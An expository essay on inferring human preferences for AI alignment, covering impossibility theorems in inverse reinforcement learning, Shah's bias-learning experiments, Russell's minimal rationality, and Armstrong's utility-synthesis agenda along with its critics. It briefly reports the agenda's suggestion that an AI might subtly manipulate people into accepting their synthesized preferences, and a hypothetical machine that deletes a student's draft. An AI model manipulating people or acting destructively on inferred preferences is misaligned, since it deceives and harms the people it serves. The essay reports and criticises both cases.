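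Theorem 1 and Lemma 6 have complete proofs that assume nothing about programming languages, but the simplicity results depend on the language. Anyone could invent a language in which the true pair has the program "0" and every other pair needs an enormously long one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore proved these results for languages in which a few basic operations, such as negating a function or finding the largest item in a list, add at most some constant *c* to a program's length. Whether a language with a given *c* is "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, so the general claim about human policies and reasonable languages is only semi-formal.

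They also conjecture that any explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they support this only with qualitative arguments. An acceptable explanation would have to include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle questions people disagree about. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of choices between gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

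The conjecture is plausible, but the case against Occam's razor holds even if it is false, because the sensible explanation would still only tie in simplicity with the degenerate ones and with its own negative. If the conjecture is true, the razor favours the wrong answers. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not the negated pair, because the minus signs do not change the relative complexity of the two parts.

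Evidence about a person's reasoning might reveal preferences better than behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently. She holds a full house that only four tens can beat, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. An observer who could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell them apart, provided the observer knew what each part of her reasoning represented. Armstrong's later plan uses this kind of evidence by looking for preferences in people's mental models.

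### Learning the biases from data

In his own research, Shah studied how little an observer can assume about a person and still infer their preferences. His standard example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student is rational might conclude that students like missing deadlines. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out that an observer who attributes the behaviour to an excessive taste for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

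They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the planner, whatever its biases. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, but this was not enough, because someone who maximises a reward and someone who minimises its negative act alike everywhere. They needed a further assumption and tried two. Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer already knows the true reward in some tasks, and learns the planner from those. Algorithm 2 assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrations. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

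The tests used mazes on a 14 × 14 grid with rewards on seven squares. The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal agent, five agents with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. On average across the demonstrators, assuming the demonstrator was optimal earned 67.0%, and assuming it was noisily rational earned 79.7%. Algorithm 1 earned 89.5% and Algorithm 2 earned 86.4%.

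When Algorithm 2 skipped its initial training on an optimal agent, it earned just 2.6%. Yet this version was the best at predicting what the optimal demonstrator would do in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, with 72.4% accuracy against 63.6% for the full algorithm. As Theorem 1 allows, it modelled behaviour better while learning almost nothing about the rewards behind it.

Using a neural network as the planner also reduced performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning procedure scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact procedure outperformed the learned planners every time. The exact procedure did far worse with most of the noisy demonstrators,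 falling to 8.7% for one whose only fault was noise. It averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, all of them simulated.

In the interview, Shah said that with these assumptions one could "maybe, kind of, sort of" do better in simplified settings. He considered his results mixed but more negative than positive, and was not sure how anyone would get around the problem. He thought people do it by using themselves as a model of the other person's planner, asking what they would want if they were acting that way. This requires the other person to think similarly, even if their tastes differ, so a machine that does not think like a person cannot use itself as the model. The method also works less well across cultures, and Shah had noticed Americans struggling to understand how Indians see family expectations.

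### Russell's reply

Perry put Armstrong's claim to Russell in their October 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute. Russell agreed that people are not perfectly rational. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, played losing moves, so an observer who assumed perfect rationality would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. But Russell did not accept that recovering preferences from behaviour is fundamentally impossible.

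His example was the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves he could find, and that his joy at winning was a failed attempt to look unhappy. Russell connected this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea of radical interpretation, in which an outside observer can reach the opposite of any reasonable explanation. He objected that this makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned every time he had an obvious checkmate in one move, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win.

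Russell proposed starting with choices that take little calculation and working back from there. This requires an assumption he called "minimal rationality", that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, for example, prefers the money. Shah had suggested much the same ten months earlier, adding that people become less likely to find the best action as a task requires more computation. He left open how an observer would know when a choice is obvious.

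Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer needs an assumption from outside the behaviour. Minimal rationality is such an assumption, so relying on it does not refute their theorem. Russell did not think he and Armstrong radically disagreed. The possibility of radical interpretation did not worry him, because people routinely infer each other's preferences reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann start from the same fact and conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation.

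They actually disagree about how much such an assumption rules out. Minimal rationality rules out a Kasparov who wants to lose, or a person who takes an apple but wants an orange, because both would be failing at obvious choices. But it allows a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does, since someone with that reward function always makes the obvious choice. Under that function, Lee Sedol wanted to play every one of his losing moves. To avoid that conclusion, the observer must also assume that a preference shown in easy positions still holds in hard ones.

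This is safe in Go and chess because everyone knows the aim of the game. It is much less safe for a question such as how much a person cares about descendants they will never meet, because there are few easy choices from which to infer the answer. Even easy choices can mislead. Deciding what to pay for chocolate takes little calculation, but an irrelevant number can change the price a person is willing to pay.

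Whether a choice is obvious also depends on which options the person is considering. Russell thought people depart from rationality most by choosing within a hierarchy of commitments. During the interview he could have started trading stocks or set fire to the building for the insurance money, but he kept answering questions because he had agreed to record a podcast. An observer who did not know about the agreement would compare his answers with options he was not considering.

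### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2024) later made the disagreement more precise in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies the standard assumptions about how people choose, including perfect optimality and noisy rationality. If a person is noisily rational, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. An optimal person's behaviour reveals less. Someone who always takes the apple from a bowl of apples, oranges and pears doesn't show whether they prefer oranges to pears, while someone who makes random mistakes will take their second choice more often than their third.

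The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Suppose a person's behaviour shows that buying a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning is worth 1 to them. The prize may be worth 10, or it may be worth nothing and the pleasure of buying a ticket worth 1. If the chance rises to one in two, the ticket is worth 5 in the first case and still 1 in the second. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same is true when the discount factor changes.

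More data from the same environment does not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives one reason why: behaviour never reveals a bonus that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. Observing the agent in other environments is more informative, as Amin and Singh had found for optimal agents. A survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports a proof that if those environments have sufficiently different dynamics, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer, even if it is not fully identified.

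Skalse and Abate also worked out how wrong an assumption about the person can be before the inference fails. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, the inference tolerates no error in that assumption. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and needs the full ranking of policies can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. If the observer needs only the best policy, it is enough that in every state the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. This is close to Russell's minimal rationality, but it has to hold for hard choices as well as obvious ones. A Go player who usually misses the best move in difficult positions fails this condition.

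When the assumption is wrong, the algorithm still returns an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is well defined but need not be the agent's own. The agent's beliefs are also unknown. Someone may take the apple because they wrongly think the orange is rotten. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines what an observer can still predict about the agent's choices when that model is uncertain.

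Recent methods make their normative assumptions more explicit. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of optimal, and keep only the reward functions consistent with every limit. They prove that sufficiently varied demonstrators can be enough to recover the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if none of them behaves optimally.

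In the fruit example, the rewards for the apple and the orange are scaled to add up to 1. If the person takes the apple and the declared limit is 0.1, the orange's reward can be at most 0.1 higher than the apple's. If the limit is 1, every reward function fits again, as in Theorem 1. The limits have to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

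*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models playing a game over several rounds. It estimates a model's preferences together with its tendency to repeat itself, plan only one step ahead or make random lapses. The estimates reflect how far a preference and a mistake could each explain the same move, but only for the kinds of mistake the researchers specified beforehand.

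## Armstrong's plan for a utility function and Shah's case against it

Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that nobody can infer a person's preferences without first making an assumption about that person. Armstrong concluded that researchers should choose the assumption openly and build on it. In June 2019 he posted a plan for doing so, Research Agenda v0.9. In it, he assumes that a person's preferences at a given moment are the judgments they make inside their own mental models. When people lie about what they want, their words differ from what they are modelling, and Armstrong relies on the mental model instead of the words.

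Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the plan has two parts, finding these judgments and combining them into a utility function. People argue mostly about the second part, but he considered the first more important because it determines which judgments there are to combine.

### Finding the pieces

Armstrong calls a judgment that compares situations differing in one respect a partial preference. Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels about it. For example, someone going to the cinema would like to bring a friend. Their mental model contains the film, themselves, and whether the friend comes, and leaves out almost everything else.

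People have only a few such models in mind at any moment, so the plan also counts the ones they would form if someone asked them a short question. The question is short because long questioning can create preferences people did not have before. The plan gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may not fit them.

A machine also has to know what the parts of a mental model refer to. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and Armstrong wanted to solve it by testing predictions. If a pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, it should predict that the person will eat. If it appears only when the person is having sex, it doesn't stand for hunger. He warned that a researcher could make almost any interpretation fit by picking a complicated enough pattern. He expected much of this work to come from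 neuroscience, though an AI might infer some models indirectly, for example from what people say when they have no reason to lie.

Mental models contain information that behaviour lacks. To claim that someone who takes an apple really wants the orange, an observer would have to find a mental model in which that person judges the orange better. The starting assumption is still normative, as Armstrong acknowledged, because a brain scan cannot show that a machine ought to serve these judgments.

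### Combining them

Armstrong sorts partial preferences into three main kinds. Some are about the world, such as wanting GDP to rise. Others are about the person's identity, such as wanting to believe only true things. Wanting to understand black holes is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. The third kind is meta-preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.

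The machine then extends each preference to unfamiliar situations. It groups the cinema preference with others about films and friends, and uses them to work out, for example, whether a friend in virtual reality counts as company. It also has to put the preferences on a common scale, because the scale of any one utility function is arbitrary. Armstrong's method at the time was mean-max normalisation, which gives the average outcome a score of 0 and the best outcome 1.

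Finally, the machine weights the scores and combines them. By default it adds up preferences about the world. For identity preferences, which Armstrong considered more fragile, it uses a smoothed version of the minimum, so that none of them loses too much. Meta-preferences can change the weights. For example, the default does not favour wanting to be thin over wanting cake now, but many people want their long-term goals to take priority, and the synthesis would give those goals more weight.

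The process also removes factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the machine keeps the wishes for happiness and respect but steers them away from that person. The process does not correct morals, so a cruel person's utility function would be cruel.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and a person has one preference about health and another about pleasure. The average health score is 4 and the best is 9, so normalising means subtracting 4 and dividing by 5. For pleasure, it means subtracting 6 and dividing by 4.

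| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, original score | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Pleasure, original score | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Health, normalised | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Pleasure, normalised | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum with weights 0.6 health, 0.4 pleasure | −0.08 | −0.12 | **0.20** |
| Sum with weights 0.4 health, 0.6 pleasure | **0.28** | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Lower of the two normalised scores | −0.8 | **−0.2** | −1 |

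Each method gives a different outcome. Even a small change in the weights can matter, since moving from equal weights to 55% health and 45% pleasure changes the result from A to C.

Armstrong expected this. His example was a person torn equally between total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which values the average. A powerful AI would create very different futures with a 50/50 mix and a 45/55 mix. But nobody who says they are evenly torn means it to within five percentage points, so if one mix is acceptable, the other should be too. He claimed that once the synthesis includes all of a person's preferences, small changes in method may greatly alter the outcome without making it much worse.

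The table cannot show whether he is right, because the scores would be the same whether A were an evening of cake or a fatal overdose. Armstrong's safeguard is that the synthesis would also include a strong preference for staying alive, which would count heavily against the overdose. The plan's safety therefore depends on finding every preference that matters and getting its weight roughly right, and Milli's simulations showed how much harm a missing feature can do.

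Another weakness of the normalisation is that its result depends on how the outcomes are listed. If A is listed twice, both averages change and the 0.6 and 0.4 weights pick A instead of C, even though the person's options are the same. Armstrong said he had found no normalisation with all the formal properties he would like, though several seemed acceptable.

### Why he wants a utility function

People do not have utility functions, but Armstrong wanted one because it is stable. Someone who prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and mousse to maple pie will keep accepting swaps and end up where they began. If each swap costs a little, they lose money. Most people notice the cycle and stop, but then their final choice depends on which dessert they were offered first. Armstrong expected people who could edit their own minds to remove such inconsistencies anyway. He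 preferred constructing a good utility function deliberately to letting preferences drift until they settled.

Perry objected that someone might want their preferences to depend on the order in which they encounter things. Armstrong replied that a utility function can take that order into account. It can even represent a moral rule, by giving 1 to obeying the rule and 0 to breaking it. This flexibility weakens his argument from stability, because if a utility function can represent preferences that drift, having one does not prevent drift. The stability has to come from the designers' choice of function.

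### Ideal selves

Many philosophers want the machine to serve the preferences a person would hold in reflective equilibrium, after ideal reflection has brought their preferences and meta-preferences into agreement. Armstrong distrusted this goal because very simple preferences reach equilibrium most easily. Someone who is indifferent to everything is already in equilibrium. Armstrong thought that if many different people would arrive at the same simple values, the process must be throwing away most of what they started with.

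Armstrong described how this could go wrong in a story about a man who keeps improving himself. The first version, Armstrong 1, wants to be more altruistic. Later versions extend their concern to animals, then to all living things, and then, because viruses blur the boundary of life, to everything worthwhile. Armstrong 6 values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to wipe out life and preserve the remaining objects. Each version becomes what the previous one wanted to be, but the first would be horrified by the last.

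One reader imagined a person showing the story to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first mistake and what general rule forbids it, and the person cannot answer. Another reader pointed out that an eighteenth-century man could have used the same reasoning to oppose rights for black people, on the grounds that rights for women would come next. This objection is serious because letting people's starting values block later changes would also preserve their prejudices.

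Armstrong wanted each later version to answer to the original as well as to its immediate predecessor, though he did not want a complete veto. When Perry suggested that favouring one's present self was just another meta-preference, Armstrong agreed that it was a choice but said some choice was unavoidable. He thought enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, so he could not simply defer to whoever he might become. He was willing to average his present preferences with those of reasonable future selves, if somebody could define "reasonable".

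*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which Armstrong wrote with Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and Rebecca Gorman, applies this point to ideal preferences in general. Theories usually define these as what a person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. But wanting to be guided by one's informed and unhurried self is already a meta-preference, so reflection cannot provide a neutral starting point.

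### Preferences that do not exist yet

Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considered only the last really hard to deal with. Contradictory preferences are rarely exact opposites, so adding them usually produces a compromise. Taking preferences from a short period limits how much they can change, and he thought there were ways to reduce an AI's influence over the preferences it was learning. But in a new enough situation, a person has no preference to find.

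He gave the example of an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. People believe in both resisting tyranny and accepting election results, and which belief they apply here may depend on what they hear first. A stranger example was a species bred to want slavery but not enjoy it. People condemn slavery partly because it is involuntary and depends on coercion, and they are used to people usually enjoying what they want. This species would accept slavery without coercion, yet would not enjoy it.

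Armstrong therefore wanted an AI to avoid futures in which human moral categories stop working, because he thought such futures were more likely to contain something terrible than something wonderful. This did not rule out new technology. The world of Star Trek, for example, counts as familiar because its writers built it from concepts their audience already had.

### Objections to the agenda

On the forum where Armstrong posted the agenda, Wei Dai questioned the step that extends preferences to every possible world. He valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. He thought people would have to settle that by doing philosophy, which nobody understood well enough to teach to a machine. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was inadequate for this and said the problem belonged under symbol grounding. That moves the difficulty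 to an earlier stage, where the proposed test is whether a brain pattern predicts something observable. This test works for hunger but not for consciousness in an unfamiliar system, because there is no agreed observation to predict.

Another commenter agreed that some formal synthesis was needed but doubted that it should produce a utility function. A designer may want to score how a robot makes decisions, for instance whether it stays open to correction. Turning that into a score for states of the world takes several conversions. A robot with superhuman powers of prediction might trace all their effects, but if its predictions were imperfect, each conversion could introduce more errors. In the interview, Armstrong's general answer was that the alternatives he knew were ad hoc, incomplete or poorly defined. He conceded that building the utility function might lose something in practice, even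 if it loses nothing in theory.

Perry raised "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton arguing that general methods using large amounts of computation have repeatedly beaten systems built on human insight. Charlie Steiner had made a similar criticism in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*. He liked Armstrong's plan more than most value learning proposals, but it reminded him of early image recognition systems, which relied on features designed by hand. Much larger models with far fewer hand-designed features later outperformed them.

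Steiner did not think a larger model would be enough by itself. Human values appear at a particular level of description, above biology and below population statistics, and a model trained only to predict will tend to move to a lower level. This matters when circumstances change. A person who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but a machine that had learned this wish as a description of organs would try to prevent it. Steiner also distrusted using meta-preferences, because people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

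Armstrong replied to Perry that Sutton's lesson applies where researchers can check the result, such as whether a program has won a game or labelled a picture correctly. Nobody has a correct utility function to compare with the machine's, so researchers can't tell from any amount of data that the synthesis has oversimplified someone's values. Armstrong put in constraints by hand to rule out such disasters. The lack of a correct function to compare against is a good reason to have some constraints, but it also means that nobody can check whether he picked the right ones. He wanted people to experiment with the process and see where it failed.

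Armstrong also expected people to reject almost any account of their preferences that a machine gave them, simply because a machine had produced it, and he had no solution to this. He compared this objection to Gödel's self-referential statements, since the best synthesis would be one that nobody had used. The agenda suggests involving the person in the construction and perhaps, if the result seemed safe, having the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine even less. Armstrong was also unsure how a fixed utility function could leave room for the moral growth that people want.

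He estimated about a 10% chance that the whole plan would work and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods.

### Shah's case against optimising the result

Shah agreed with the comparison to Sutton's essay and with Steiner's doubts about matching human concepts. But his disagreement with Armstrong went further, because he did not want a machine to optimise an inferred utility function over the long term. He had explained why in the Value Learning sequence, a series of forum posts he began in October 2018. The sequence distinguishes ambitious value learning, which seeks a utility function good enough to optimise without limit, from narrow value learning, which finds out what someone wants in a particular task. Shah considered IRL a form of narrow value learning, in which an owner can correct her household robot the next day if it wrongly infers that she wants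 the dishes left to soak.

In his December 2018 interview, he used voting to explain why the first was so risky. Giving each person one vote is sensible while nobody can create more voters at will. If people could copy themselves, whoever made the most copies could win every election. People would presumably argue and change the rule. A machine optimising a utility function inferred before copying existed would follow whatever that function implied about copies, even though nobody had considered the question.

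This is Armstrong's problem of underdefined values, and Shah largely agreed with him about the problem. Armstrong wanted to write caution about unfamiliar situations into the utility function, while Shah wanted people to keep deciding what they value as their circumstances change. Gathering data in advance would not solve the problem. In response to one of Shah's posts, Wei Dai noted that putting someone through different simulated lives would give them different values, so the experiment would change what it was meant to measure.

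Shah also rejected the argument that a very intelligent machine must pursue a long-term goal because it would otherwise lose value through inconsistency. Every pattern of behaviour, even a robot's aimless twitching, maximises some utility function. Armstrong relied on the same fact when he said that a utility function can represent any preferences. Shah concluded from it that a machine can be consistent without pursuing goals in the dangerous sense, so designers are free to build one that does not pursue them.

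Besides corrigibility, he saw several ways to do this. One was to build systems that follow norms. Such a system learns mainly what it must not do, as people do when they join a new workplace, and does not need a complete account of what is good. Another was amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed. A person uses AI assistants to answer questions too hard to answer alone, and researchers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, then repeat the process. A third was debate. None of these approaches requires anyone to write down everything a person values before the machine is switched on.

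Armstrong replied that if an AI is ever really aligned with people, and not merely limited in what it can do, somebody must by then have dealt with nearly all the problems on his list, "directly or indirectly". He admitted that his claim depended heavily on that phrase, but he expected that people would have to solve many of the problems directly.

Armstrong also thought that the alternatives relied on human preferences more than they appeared to. A low-impact AI has to treat a nuclear war as important and switching on an orange light as unimportant. Both have physical effects that spread across the universe, so the AI needs human preferences to tell them apart. He said that Hitler, Gandhi and Thanos, the comic-book villain who wants to kill half the universe, would all agree about which had the larger impact. This supports Shah's case as much as Armstrong's, because if such different people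 agree about impact, a machine can learn to judge it without synthesising anyone's complete utility function.

Shah could accept the word "indirectly", because people who keep control of their machines can work out what they value over centuries, and may never need to finish. He and Armstrong mainly disagree about whether people can safely postpone the question. Armstrong feared that as AI grew more powerful, people would face situations so unfamiliar that their judgment would fail, perhaps without their noticing. Corrigibility does not help when the person giving the corrections no longer knows what to ask for. But a utility function written beforehand would rely on the judgments of people who knew even less about the new situation, so this danger is a stronger argument for moving slowly than for settling the function early.

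### Preferences as a target since 2019

Shah, who later joined DeepMind, did not return to his original plan, which was based on the reasoning that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility and so needed the right utility function. He told AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI risk, that he no longer agreed with that reasoning.

Armstrong concentrated on the problem he had called the hardest. In 2022 he co-founded Aligned AI with Gorman and worked on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept correctly to situations unlike those in which a machine learned it. If every smiling face in the training photographs has the word "happy" printed on it, a classifier could be responding to the smile or to the word. The aim is for the machine to retain both interpretations and detect when the smile and the word no longer appear together, much as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* had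 to when its two sensors gave conflicting readings. This work pursues one part of the 2019 agenda without first having to synthesise all of a person's preferences.

In 2024 Russell joined Vincent Conitzer and others in arguing that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, should guide developers when people give an AI conflicting feedback. Armstrong had deliberately left disagreement between people out of his agenda, though he told Perry that the hardest theoretical part would be preferences for other people to suffer. There is no sharp line between a harmless wish to beat someone at chess and a harmful wish to see them dropped into acid. *Combining individual preference utility functions* finds the same difficulty in separating a wish for higher status from a wish for others to have less.

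*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences are the right target at all. It argues that they leave out the reasons behind people's choices, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. If so, Armstrong's normalisation step has a deeper problem than the lack of an ideal formula, because it requires a common scale that does not exist for those values. The paper instead proposes that the people affected by an AI negotiate standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the AI be aligned with those standards. This resembles the norm-following Shah favoured, and it leaves open who would negotiate and what happens when they cannot agree.

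*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the criticism to institutions, since an AI that serves a company faithfully can still do harm if the company's aims are bad. It proposes "thick" models of value, which separate what people lastingly care about from passing wants. Armstrong tried to draw the same distinction with meta-preferences, but he then compressed everything into a single score.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends replacing the single utility score with a lexicographic utility, a list of scores in order of importance, in which the second score matters only when the first is tied. A single utility function can rank obeying a shutdown command above a machine's task, but the paper shows that a machine cannot fully learn such a function from preference data, even when the person supplying the data is perfectly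 rational. Armstrong's function for a moral rule, which gives 1 for obeying and 0 for breaking it, scores all ways of obeying equally. A lexicographic utility that puts this score first can compare them on the next score, and no gain there can justify breaking the rule.
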